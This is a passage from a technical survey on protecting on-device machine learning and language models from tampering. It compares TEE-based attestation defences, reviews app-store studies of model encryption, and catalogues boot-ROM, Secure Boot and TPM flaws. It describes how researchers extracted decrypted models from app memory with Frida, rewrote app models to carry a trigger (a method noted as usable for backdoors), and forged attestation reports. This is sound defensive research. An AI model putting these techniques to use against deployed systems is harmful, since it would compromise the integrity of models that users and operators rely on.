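| Altered layers | Escapes one round | Escapes 10 rounds | Escapes 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

If one layer has been altered, the TEE needs eight rounds on average to choose it, and the model has produced about 800 tokens by then. This would be too late if the attacker only wanted to change one short answer. The maker can check more often or choose more layers, but either change slows the model.

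The formula assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE checks it. If it fails only half the time, a single altered layer goes undetected in each round with a probability of 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.9375. Over 20 rounds, that probability is about 0.27, compared with 0.07 if the layer always fails. If an edit leaves every bit of the watermark unchanged, the layer passes every check.

The TEE could solve this by comparing a hash of each chosen layer with a stored reference hash. It already copies those layers into its own memory, so it wouldn't need another copy. An altered layer would fail the comparison whenever the TEE chose it. Hashing time would depend on the size of the layers.

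*AttestLLM* assumes that secure boot has verified the bootloader and the kernel, that the operating system remains trustworthy afterwards, and that a hypervisor (software that runs beneath the operating system and controls it) detects changes to the model's memory. An attacker might show the TEE the genuine model while running a different one. The paper explains how the hypervisor should prevent this, but doesn't report trying the attack.

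### Running the whole model inside a TEE

Running the whole model inside a TEE would protect it from an intruder in the operating system, but few models fit. Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) report in *GUARANTEE* that a typical TrustZone system has only 16 to 64 MiB of protected memory. The device has to load a larger model in pieces for every input. Chen and colleagues found that image classifiers ran 12.34 times slower on average inside SGX than they did normally.

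GuaranTEE uses Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which can create protected virtual machines called realms. A realm can use as much of the device's memory as the system can spare. The process works as follows:

1. The device downloads a realm image, containing an operating system and the software needed to run the model, from a party that has verified it.
2. Arm's firmware copies the image into protected memory and measures it.
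3. The model's provider checks an attestation report from the realm.
4. If the report is satisfactory, the provider sends the model over an encrypted connection.

The provider knows which model the realm received because the provider sent it. The measured image doesn't contain the model, so a third party would need more than this measurement to identify the model.

Siby and colleagues tested an image classifier in Arm's simulator because no hardware with CCA was available. Running the model in a realm took 1.7 times as many processor instructions as running it in an ordinary virtual machine. Instruction counts don't measure time, so the slowdown on a real phone could be quite different.

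Siby and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than AttestLLM does, one who may control the hypervisor and ordinary apps. They trust two pieces of Arm firmware, the Secure Monitor and the Realm Management Monitor, so the device needs a boot chain that verifies both. A hostile hypervisor could still refuse to run the realm. Unless the realm signs the result first, the hypervisor could also alter it on its way to the monitoring service.

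*TZ-LLM* (2025) runs language models in TrustZone despite its limited protected memory. It loads and decrypts later parts of the model while the processor works on earlier ones. The first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than with the same model outside TrustZone. The design is mainly for secrecy. To ensure integrity as well, a vendor would need the code in TrustZone to verify each part of the model before using it, and secure boot to verify that code.

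A flaw in a complicated program running in a TEE could also expose the keys and other programs there. In October 2026, researchers proposed running models in TrustZone as WebAssembly, a portable program format. WebAssembly programs run in a sandbox, a software barrier that limits which memory they can use. The sandbox could keep a fault in the inference code from affecting the rest of the TEE, but it is also software in the TEE, so the device's boot chain has to protect it too.

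### Checking work done outside the TEE

Slalom, an earlier system that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, keeps only the smaller calculations in the TEE. An untrusted processor does the large matrix multiplications, and the TEE checks the answers with a method called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the processor claims that A × B = C, where A, B and C are tables of n × n numbers. The TEE picks a random list of n numbers, r, and tests whether:

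A × (B × r) = C × r

The test needs about 3n² multiplications, while calculating A × B the usual way needs n³. If n is 1000, that's 3 million instead of 1 billion. A wrong answer will probably fail the test, because the processor has no access to r in advance.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, Slalom took 1.72 times as long as running the model normally on the main processor. With a graphics card, it took about six times as long, since the data had to go back and forth between the card and the TEE. The method catches a processor that uses altered weights, but only if the TEE has the right weights. If an attacker changed the model file before the TEE read it, the arithmetic would still be correct, so the method would miss the change unless the TEE verified the file's hash first.

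### Proof of a single output

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built a system for microcontrollers that attaches a proof to each output:

1. The user sends the device a fresh challenge and a token that permits one run of the model.
2. The device checks the token and starts the inference code in a protected area.
3. The code reads the camera or other sensor directly and runs the model.
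4. If the run finishes without interference, the TEE produces a proof that ties the challenge to the code, the model and the result.
5. A verifier checks the proof and compares it with the expected code and model.

The verifier rejects fabricated results and results from another device, another model or an incomplete run. It doesn't need the camera image, which may be private.

The protected area is separate from both the ordinary software and the most trusted part of the TEE. With this separation, the TEE must trust 95.64% less code than in earlier designs. Ordinary software can't alter the inference code in the protected area. A flaw in the inference code can't expose the TEE's keys, but it may still let an attacker falsify the result.

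The proof added 0.83 ms to each run on a real development board. This was 0.07% of the total, so a run must have taken about 1.2 seconds. The percentage would be higher for a faster model.

Kiri and colleagues assume that secure boot has verified the TEE's code, that the code has no flaws, and that the chip can restrict direct memory access. They exclude physical attacks. Their design suits a small camera with a single-core microcontroller, but a gateway with a 4 GiB model and a full operating system would need a different design.

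### Checks on weights in memory

Checks on a model file can all miss a bit flip that happens in memory after loading. *RADAR* (2021) checks for such flips while the model is running. It divides a layer's 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the sum as a checksum. Before using the weights, the device recalculates the checksums and compares them with protected reference values.

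RADAR was designed to stop attacks that usually flip a weight's highest bit, which changes the weight by 128. Its checksum for each group of weights uses the two bits of their sum worth 128 and 256, so a single such flip always changes the checksum. If a checksum is wrong, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero, which damages the model slightly, but much less than leaving one very large error.

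In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. Ten flips had reduced the model's accuracy to below 1%, and zeroing the affected groups of weights brought it back above 69%. In a simulation, the checks added less than 1% to the processing time.

Two bit flips in the same group can cancel out, and smaller changes to the weights often leave the checksum unchanged. An intruder who can write to the model's memory could therefore choose edits that pass the check. RADAR also works only if its checking code and reference values are intact, so it protects against a malicious app that causes bit flips, but not against an intruder in the kernel.

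A device could instead rehash all the weights in memory periodically. At 1 GB a second, the gateway would need about four seconds to check its model. Doing this once an hour would use about 0.1% of one processor core's time. However, an altered model could run for up to an hour before the check detected it, and an intruder in the kernel could still disable the check.

### Comparison

| Defence | Tested on | Cost | Catches | Misses | Has to trust |
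|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMGuard | 43 Android apps | 449 ms at start-up | A swapped model in an unaltered app | An attacker who edits the app's code | The app and operating system |
| Full check of signed packs | Raspberry Pi 5 | 4.55 ms for a small pack | All nine invalid packs tested | Poisoned content with a valid signature | The verifier, its keys and the stored sequence number |
| GPU hashing | Intel graphics processors | Seconds for 100 GB (estimate) | Any change to the bytes it hashes | A file swapped before a second read | The graphics processor and, in the full design, Intel TDX |
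| DeepAttest | PC with SGX; simulated graphics card | 7.2%; 4.4% | Unapproved models and random noise | Edits that cancel out or are outside the marked layers | The TEE and its timer |
| AttestLLM | Arm computer with Android 13 | 8.3% to 9.3% | Retrained layers, once the TEE chooses them | Edits that keep the watermark; short attacks between checks | Secure boot, the operating system, the hypervisor and the TEE |
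| GuaranTEE | Arm simulator | 1.7 times the instructions | By design, changes made by the operating system or hypervisor | Refusal to run; altered results if unsigned | Verified Arm firmware |
| TZ-LLM | Arm board | 5.2% to 28.3% longer to the first token | By design, attempts to read the model from outside | A tampered file, unless the TEE also verifies it | Verified TrustZone software |
| VECODI | Microcontroller board | 0.83 ms, or 0.07% | By design, forged results and results from another model | Flaws in the inference code; physical attacks | Secure boot and flawless TEE code |
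| RADAR | ResNet-18; simulated processor | Less than 1% | 9.6 out of 10 bit flips | Flips that cancel out; small edits | The checking code and reference values |

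## How widely models in published apps are protected

Several research groups have downloaded apps from stores and examined the models inside. Most were studying theft, so they counted how many models were encrypted. Their figures are much less useful for estimating how many apps would detect an altered model.

### Encrypted models on Android

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps, including new and trending apps from Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. It found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) stored them unencrypted.

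"Protected" meant encrypted in this study. To recognise encryption, the researchers measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are:

entropy = −Σ p(b) × log2 p(b)

Here p(b) is the share of the file's bytes with value b, and the sum covers all 256 possible values. If every value is equally common, the entropy is 8, the maximum. Encrypted files come very close to 8, while most unencrypted model files were between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also look random. An app with an unencrypted model counted as unprotected even if it checked the model's hash on every load.

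The results differed greatly between stores:

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Share of these with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

Of the apps that contained models, 77% came from 360 Mobile Assistant, so it dominates the overall figure of 41% with unencrypted models. On Google Play alone, the figure was about 74%. The share is also higher when counting models instead of apps. The researchers found 4,254 of 6,522 models unencrypted, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%.

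Whether an app's models are encrypted depends partly on who supplied the software. More than 79% of apps using software from SenseTime, which sells face recognition tools, had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of apps using Google's TensorFlow. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Many developers may therefore have received encryption with a licensed model rather than choosing it themselves.

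The scanning software also made mistakes. In a test, it missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning. The researchers also examined 23 Google Play apps that it had listed as having encrypted models, and found that two didn't use encryption and one didn't use machine learning.

An earlier scan by Xu and colleagues, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019), also found most models unprotected, according to later papers. It searched for models by file extension and counted a file as encrypted if the machine learning framework couldn't read it. Sun and colleagues say this test overcounts encrypted files, because a framework may also fail to read an unusual format. The two studies' rates therefore can't show whether protection improved between 2019 and 2020, and both are now too old to describe current apps.

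Leaving a model unencrypted can be reasonable. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from Google Play apps and found that 182 were identical models from a Google framework. Encrypting a model that many other apps contain in readable form would hide very little, though the app would still benefit from checking that nobody had altered its own copy.

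### Recovering encrypted models from memory

Sun and colleagues also tested how well encryption protected models from someone running the app on their own phone. A phone has to decrypt a model before using it, so they looked for the decrypted copy in memory:

1. They ran the app with Frida, a tool that inserts code into running programs.
2. The inserted code recorded the size of each large block of memory that the app requested.
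3. Just before the app released a block, the code copied its contents.
4. The researchers searched the copies for signs of a model, such as "conv1" and "relu", which are common names for parts of a neural network. If they didn't know the format, they looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

If this failed, they could copy the app's whole working memory or intercept the functions that load and decrypt models. One app decrypted its model with a JavaScript program that was itself encrypted, but the model still appeared in a copy of the app's memory. Another encrypted each model, packed them into one file and encrypted that file as well, but the researchers still recovered the models.

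The researchers tried 82 apps and got the machine learning feature to run in 29. In some of the others, the feature required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper reports 66%. They chose the Chinese apps to favour widely shared models and a variety of app types, so 62% isn't an estimate for all apps with encrypted models. However, 347 apps used the same models and protection as the 18.

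Encryption can hinder tampering as well as theft, because an attacker who has only the encrypted file can't easily make a chosen change to the model. But an attacker who can insert code into the app can copy or alter the decrypted weights. An app can encrypt a model without checking its integrity, or check it without encrypting it, so the share of apps that encrypt their models could be higher or lower than the share that verify them.

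The researchers contacted 12 vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware support.

### Altered models that still ran

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about integrity, although it too was aimed at preventing theft. The tool adds a watermark to a finished model so that its owner can later recognise a stolen copy. The researchers imagined an app store adding the watermark with the developer's permission.

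Like TYPHON, the tool makes an editable version of an app's model. It then changes some of the weights so that the model gives a chosen answer when its input contains a particular pattern, and rebuilds the app with the altered model. An attacker could use the same steps to insert a backdoor.

The researchers collected 63,121 Google Play apps in categories likely to use image recognition and found TensorFlow Lite models in 403. Their account of the collection gives no date. The 2021 scan found such models in 101 of 62,822 Google Play apps from similar categories, so their use apparently grew about fourfold.

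The tool succeeded on 327 of the 403 apps (81%). Success meant that the rebuilt app kept working and gave the expected answer to the watermark pattern. That answer shows that the app was running the altered weights rather than a clean copy.

An effective hash check would have stopped the app or made it reject the altered model, so the 327 apps had no effective local check on the model they ran in the test. DeepPayload's trial on 116 apps provides similar indirect evidence.

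The other 76 apps didn't necessarily check their models. Some had protection against repackaging, which may detect a new signing key without examining the model. In others, the tool couldn't extract the encrypted model. The share of apps that verified their models could therefore be much smaller than 19%.

The THEMIS team found that only 21 (1.5%) of the 1,366 models in the 403 apps were encrypted. They counted only TensorFlow Lite models and looked for standard file names, so they could easily have missed encrypted models with other names. The low share therefore doesn't show that developers had abandoned encryption since 2020. The team recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while the method from 2020 recovered only seven.

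### Apps and system models on Apple devices

Researchers scan iPhone apps less often because they find them harder to collect and analyse. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues gathered 2,907 apps by the end of September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They had chosen 390 of the apps because their Android versions contained models, so the overall proportion is too high to represent the App Store. Among the 2,312 top free apps in the sample, 190 (8%) contained a model.

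The study doesn't give a protection rate for these models. The most common framework was Apple's Core ML, which the researchers treated as partly closed because they could see a model's structure but not easily extract its weights. Core ML offers little secrecy if the same model is readable elsewhere. The researchers found 62 models that developers had converted to Core ML for iPhones but left in the TensorFlow Lite format on Android, where anyone could read the weights.

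More recent evidence suggests Core ML files can be easier to read than this. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles that Apple ships with its operating systems. They reported readable weights in 368 and found no encryption they recognised in any of the formats.

They also edited models on a virtual iPhone whose system restrictions they had removed. Changing four weights (16 bytes) in a model that helps arrange suggestions reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They found nothing in the code they inspected that verified the weights when the phone used them. The only barrier they observed was the seal on the system volume, which they had to suspend before making the change. Restarting the phone restored the seal and the original predictions.

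These are Apple's models, so the result doesn't give a rate for App Store apps. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on Core ML to detect altered weights. An app and the models it downloads are outside the sealed system volume, so the seal that protected Apple's models wouldn't protect them.

### Checks that a scan cannot see

Some apps could be safer than scans of their downloaded packages suggest, because a server or the operating system may make further checks. A bank's server could use attestation to reject a rebuilt app, even if the altered model works on the phone. Android's signature check at installation also protects bundled models that a scan counts as unencrypted.

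Models that apps download after installation are harder to count. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine learning libraries but no model, and concluded that these apps must download one. To confirm this, they would have had to run each app and trigger the download, which wasn't practical for tens of thousands of apps. Researchers also can't tell from a package scan whether such an app verifies the file it downloads, unless they analyse its code.

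None of these scans measured how many apps verify a model at load time. They also weren't designed to count apps that download language models, and most of the models they found process images. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues list only one research tool, MMGuard, in the category that includes load-time hash checks, and describe the area as underexplored. To measure how common these checks are, researchers could alter one byte of each app's model on an otherwise intact phone and record whether the app or its server rejected the change.

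### Legal duties in the European Union

Two EU laws may lead more developers to check their models. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers most commercial hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It would therefore apply to the shop gateway and many phone apps.

If the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that it is relevant, a product must protect stored data, programs and configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised, and must report corruption. The act doesn't specifically mention model weights here, but the requirement should cover a model file on the gateway because the file is stored data. Manufacturers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates and must distribute those updates securely. They must normally provide this support for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if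 that is shorter.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The integrity and update requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The reference to the user matters when the owner and a remote service have different interests. A shopkeeper who deliberately installs another model on their own gateway has authorised the change, so the integrity requirement doesn't oblige the vendor to prevent it, even if the monitoring service would no longer trust the alerts.

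Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies only to high-risk AI systems. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This general duty would cover an intruder's edits to a deployed model. The article also lists specific threats, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and misleading inputs, but it doesn't mention replacing a model file on a device.

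A gateway that detects falls without identifying anyone probably isn't a high-risk system under the act, but one that recognises people by their faces could be. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

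Neither law requires a device to attest its model to a remote verifier. Both describe the protection a product must provide and let the manufacturer choose a suitable method. The gateway's vendor might satisfy the integrity requirements with signed packages and a protected load-time check, without giving the monitoring service any way to verify which model is running.

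## Failures of boot chains, TPMs and attestation keys

A check on a model file relies on the boot code in the chip, the firmware, the security hardware and the keys that sign attestation reports. Attackers or researchers have compromised each of these in shipped products. Manufacturers could usually fix faults in ordinary software with an update, but a fault in the silicon lasts as long as the device.

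### Flaws in read-only boot code

Secure boot starts from code in read-only memory, the boot ROM, because nobody can alter it after manufacture. For the same reason, the manufacturer can't correct it. None of these five flaws has a repair for chips already sold:

| Flaw | Made public | Affected chips | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusée Gelée | April 2018 | NVIDIA Tegra chips before the X2, including the Nintendo Switch's | USB connection and a restart into recovery mode |
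| checkm8 | September 2019 | Apple A5 to A11, including the iPhone 4S to X | USB connection and a restart into update mode |
| MediaTek flaw | 2020 | MT8163V | Equipment that makes the chip malfunction briefly |
| Tegra X2 flaw | December 2025 | All Tegra X2 chips, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 | USB connection |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5, including the iPhone XS to 11 | USB connection to a small circuit board, in update mode |

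checkm8 exploits code that keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote the advisory on it for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. They knew of no practical remedy except replacing the phone, but noted that a restart undoes the attacker's changes to the phone's software.

The newer flaw, usbliter8, combines two mistakes. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the USB controller moves its write position back by 24 bytes after every three messages, which is correct only if the messages are full length. With shorter messages, the position gradually moves back into memory used by other parts of the boot code. A separate unit should confine the controller to its own area, but Apple's boot code left that unit in a mode that allows all access. Apple configured the unit correctly from the A14 chip onwards.

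An attacker can then start an unsigned copy of iBoot, the bootloader, and nothing later in the chain has to be genuine. TechSpot reports that altered firmware survives restarts, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence because an ordinary restart runs the original boot code, which should refuse an unsigned iBoot. TechSpot also notes that the iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS. None can remove the flaw, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* says the same of operating system updates in general.

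Neither exploit breaks the Secure Enclave by itself, although Paradigm Shift, the company that published usbliter8, warns that control of the boot ROM may open new ways to attack it. According to Hatleback and colleagues, an attacker without the phone's PIN or the owner's fingerprint can't reach the data the enclave protects. A stranger who borrows a locked iPhone for a few minutes therefore probably can't edit the model inside one of its apps, but the phone's owner knows the PIN and has as much time as they like.

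On a phone that someone has started this way, an app's hash check can read the genuine model file and pass while altered system software changes the model in memory. App Attest has no field for the phone's boot state, so the app's server may not detect anything unusual either. As of 19 June 2026, The Hacker News knew of no public report of attackers using usbliter8.

### Three answers to one Tegra flaw

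NVIDIA's Tegra chips are closer to the shop gateway because NVIDIA also uses them on its Jetson boards. Their recovery mode lets a manufacturer load software over USB and accepts only signed commands. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reports that the code handling ordinary USB requests could copy as many bytes as the connected computer requested, up to 65,535, even when the correct response was two bytes long. The extra bytes overwrote the stored address of the instructions the processor would run next. An attacker could trigger this before the chip checked any signature.

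The attacker's program then runs before the chip locks away the secrets in its fuses, so the program can read them. It can also load code at the processor's highest privilege level, above the programs in TrustZone. A single fault therefore defeats secure boot, the TEE and any device key that depends on those fuses. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018) lists some Tegra mobile processors released before 2016 as affected.

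NVIDIA designed its chips to apply small boot ROM patches stored in fuses, but manufacturers shut off access to those fuses when they prepare a device for sale. NVIDIA could therefore correct chips it hadn't yet shipped. For the rest, Temkin proposed only telling owners, so that they could move to other devices.

Companies that built products on these chips reacted differently. Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables recovery mode in its affected products, even if a customer later goes back to older software. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer reach it through recovery mode. The update also prevents anyone from using recovery mode to rescue a device whose software has failed.

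Toradex, which makes small computer modules for other companies' products, listed its affected modules and planned no action. Its notice, *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018), points out that the flaw matters only to customers who use secure boot. A module without secure boot would already start an attacker's software.

A third buyer got no public answer. Jain, in *BootROM Recovery Mod (RCM) vulnerability on Jetson Nano [B01]*, asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether the flaw affected the Jetson Nano, a cheap AI board Jain was considering for an edge product. NVIDIA's security notice didn't mention the board. The reply referred Jain to customer support, and the thread closed automatically two weeks later.

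Temkin believed that the flaw did not affect the next generation, the Tegra X2. In December 2025, Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* showed that the X2 has its own unpatchable flaw, again in the USB recovery mode of the boot ROM. Katze wanted to make Magic Leap One headsets useful again after their maker turned off the activation servers. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) notes that NVIDIA no longer produces the chip, but edge devices often stay in service for many years after their chips are discontinued.

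The problem extends beyond USB code and beyond two manufacturers. NCC Group's *There's a Hole in Your SoC* describes how researchers ran unsigned code on a MediaTek chip by making it malfunction at the right moment during start-up. They tested one chip and suspected that others with the same start-up sequence were also vulnerable.

Remote attestation doesn't necessarily help here, because the verifier relies on the first stage after the boot ROM to report the correct digests. Suppose the shop gateway had a vulnerable Tegra chip and a separate TPM. Someone alone in the stockroom with a USB cable could replace that first stage with a version that sends the TPM the digests of the approved software. The monitoring service would then receive a correctly signed report that describes software the gateway isn't running.

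MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that owners may have to replace flawed devices. A gateway vendor that can't afford replacements can lock the cabinet, block the USB port or, like Cisco, disable the recovery mode. These measures make the attack harder to carry out but don't remove the flaw.

### A signed script on current Jetson boards

The vendor of a new gateway is more likely to use a recent Jetson board. In *Security Advisory*, published by the security company ONEKEY on 3 September 2026, Kaiser reported a way to bypass secure boot on the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor series.

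The fault was in a start-up script that NVIDIA wrote. The script reads a configuration file early in each start to find the encrypted main partition, but it treated part of that file as a command instead of plain text. The file could be on an unencrypted partition, so an attacker with physical access could make the script run their own commands with full privileges. Every signature in the boot chain was still valid because the attacker had changed none of the signed code.

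The timing made it worse because, at that point in the start-up sequence, a program in the board's TEE will still release the key for the main partition. ONEKEY's researchers obtained the key on a board whose partition was already encrypted.

On the shop gateway, that partition would probably hold the loader, the reference hash and the model. Someone with the key could remove the storage drive, edit all three, and put the drive back. The gateway would then start normally with secure boot on, and its load-time check would pass because the altered model would match the altered reference hash.

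Measured boot might reveal the first step, because the attack changes an option that the firmware passes to the kernel, and a gateway can record that option. But once the attacker has the key, they can restore the original setting, and later boots will produce the expected measurements. A verifier could still notice the edits if the gateway also measured the loader and the model. If the main partition had a dm-verity hash tree with a signed root digest, the kernel would reject the altered blocks, which encryption alone doesn't ensure.

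ONEKEY reported this flaw on 20 May. By publication, NVIDIA had released fixes for three branches of its software but not for branch 38, which serves two Jetson Thor modules. For boards without an update, Kaiser recommends setting a password on the firmware's settings menu and replacing NVIDIA's default key with the vendor's own.

An earlier flaw, Selfblow, had a similar outcome. A Tegra bootloader loaded the next stage without first checking the load address. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* quotes the researcher as saying that the flaw "completely defeats secure boot". NVIDIA could still fix it because a bootloader is in rewritable storage, and did so in 2019, about four months after the report. The gateway in the stockroom will get such a fix only if its vendor builds, tests and distributes it.

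### Revoked loaders and test keys on PCs

Many gateways are small PCs with UEFI firmware. Attackers have bypassed Secure Boot on PCs without touching the machine.

BlackLotus is Windows malware that criminals offered for sale on hacking forums from 2022. The security company ESET published an analysis of it in March 2023. An attacker who already had administrator rights could use BlackLotus to install an old Windows bootloader with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed that flaw in January 2022, but the old bootloader still had a valid signature and wasn't on the firmware's list of revoked software. The PC therefore accepted the bootloader, and the malware used the flaw to take control before Windows started.

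This is a rollback attack on the bootloader. Microsoft was slow to revoke the old versions because doing so can stop recovery disks and older installations from starting. It introduced the revocations in stages from May 2023, and administrators had to turn on the early ones themselves, so a fully updated PC could still accept a vulnerable bootloader.

A model check running on a PC infected with BlackLotus would report whatever the intruder wanted. Measured boot is more reliable here because the firmware runs before BlackLotus and records the old bootloader's digest. A verifier that no longer accepts that digest can reject the PC.

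PKfail was a mistake in handling keys. Each UEFI device has a platform key, whose holder can change the lists of accepted and revoked software. A firmware supplier, AMI, gave manufacturers a sample key with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in its certificate and expected them to replace it. Many didn't, and the private half of one sample key leaked. In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported finding untrusted platform keys in hundreds of products from well-known manufacturers, with firmware dating from 2012 to 2024.

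Binarly found such keys in about a tenth of the firmware images it had collected. The share among PCs in use could be different, because an unpopular model counts as much as a bestseller in a collection of images. The figure also doesn't cover Arm gateways with their own boot chains.

Anyone with the leaked key and administrator rights on an affected device could add their own key to the list of keys Secure Boot accepts. Secure Boot would stay on and would accept the attacker's bootloader. A firmware update that installs a new platform key could repair this, but each manufacturer had to release one and each owner had to install it.

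### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

In 2026, the certificates behind Secure Boot on most PCs began to expire. Nobody had broken them, but they show how long a root of trust has to last and how difficult it is to replace. According to tacticalbeard's *Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*, a guide for administrators that cites Microsoft, the dates are:

| Certificate from 2011 | Expires | What it approves |
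|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the lists of accepted and revoked software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' start-up code, including most Linux loaders |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader |

A PC can still start after its Secure Boot certificates expire. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that devices without the replacements, issued in 2023, will continue to work normally. Most Windows devices receive the new certificates automatically, but some also need a firmware update from their manufacturer.

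A device that misses the Secure Boot certificate update gradually loses protection. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* explains that such a device gets no further fixes for flaws in the early start-up process. If someone discovers another loader like the one BlackLotus used, Microsoft will have no way to make that device reject it. Devices running versions of Windows that no longer receive updates don't get the new certificates unless their owners have joined Microsoft's paid extension programme.

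Organisations were still replacing the certificates when the first one expired. In a June 2026 notice reproduced by itelio, Microsoft wrote that many organisations had finished and others were nearly finished. It scheduled question sessions for July on servers, virtual machines and manufacturers' hardware.

A Linux gateway can fall outside this programme because it doesn't receive Windows updates. It will still boot with its current loader, but if its vendor later ships a loader signed only under a 2023 certificate, the gateway won't run it unless the firmware's list includes that certificate. The vendor therefore has to update the firmware's list before the loader.

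Installing the new certificates also changes PCR 7, so a gateway that has just received them looks the same to a verifier with old reference values as one on which an attacker has used a leaked PKfail key. As with a kernel update, the vendor has to send the verifier the new values and reseal any key tied to PCR 7 before the installation.

### Tapped wires and faulty voltages

A separate TPM chip exchanges data with the processor over wires on the circuit board. In 2019, security researchers published demonstrations in which they attached probes to those wires and read a laptop's disk encryption key as the TPM released it during start-up. The TPM had worked correctly. The boot measurements were right, so it sent the key in unencrypted form.

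If a gateway seals its model's key this way, anyone who can open the case can use the attack to get the model. The attack doesn't reveal the key that signs attestation reports, because that key never leaves the TPM. However, an attacker who can also send messages on the wires can give the TPM false measurements, and the TPM will sign a report containing them. The vendor can prevent simple eavesdropping by encrypting the messages between the processor and the TPM. The TPM standard allows this, but many products don't do it.

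A firmware TPM inside the main processor has no exposed wires, but attackers can still extract its secrets. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published faulTPM, an attack on the firmware TPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. They disturbed the voltage of the chip's security processor until it accepted their code, and then recovered the secrets that protect the TPM's stored data. The attack took two to three hours of physical access. The weakness is in the processor itself, so a TPM firmware update doesn't remove it.

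After such an attack, an intruder can copy the TPM's keys and sign a report for any software they choose. The report will have a valid certificate and a fresh nonce, and the log will replay correctly. The vendor's list of which TPM belongs to which shop won't reveal the forgery either, because the stolen key is the one listed for that shop.

### Weaknesses in TrustZone

Most phones and many edge boards rely on TrustZone, which shares the main processor with the ordinary operating system. *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair* (Le Guevel, 2026) cites two cases in which researchers defeated TrustZone's key protection. In one, they extracted signing keys from Qualcomm's TrustZone by observing traces that its calculations left in shared parts of the processor. In the other, they broke the scheme that protects stored keys on Samsung phones. Both companies could fix these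 flaws with updates.

Kozlov and Anufrienko (2026) presented an attack at the Black Hat Asia security conference in which they ran their own code in the boot ROM of a Qualcomm chip. They then switched off the units that keep ordinary software out of protected memory, and read part of the modem's firmware from Linux. Defences such as TZ-LLM and AttestLLM depend on this separation between ordinary software and protected memory. If it fails, an attacker can read a protected model or change the program that checks the model.

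A server can use an Android attestation certificate to check what kind of hardware, if any, protects a key. The security levels, from lowest to highest, are software, a TEE, and StrongBox, which is a separate chip with its own processor and storage. Android's documentation rates a TEE as moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware and StrongBox as highly resistant. A service worried about phone owners with laboratory equipment could require StrongBox, but it would turn away customers whose phones lack it.

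### Memory attacks on servers

Two well-known attacks from 2025 mainly concern data centres. Server processors with Intel's SGX and TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt protected programs' memory, partly so that the data centre's owner can't read it. Battering RAM used a cheap circuit board between the processor and its DDR4 memory to redirect encrypted data to addresses the attacker controlled. TEE.fail recorded the traffic to newer DDR5 memory. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, the researchers could use the repetitions to recover keys, including keys that sign attestation reports.

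Both attacks need access to the server's memory slots. Phones and small gateways usually have soldered memory and don't use these Intel and AMD features, so the results don't transfer to them directly. This shouldn't reassure edge vendors, though, because many TrustZone devices don't encrypt their memory.

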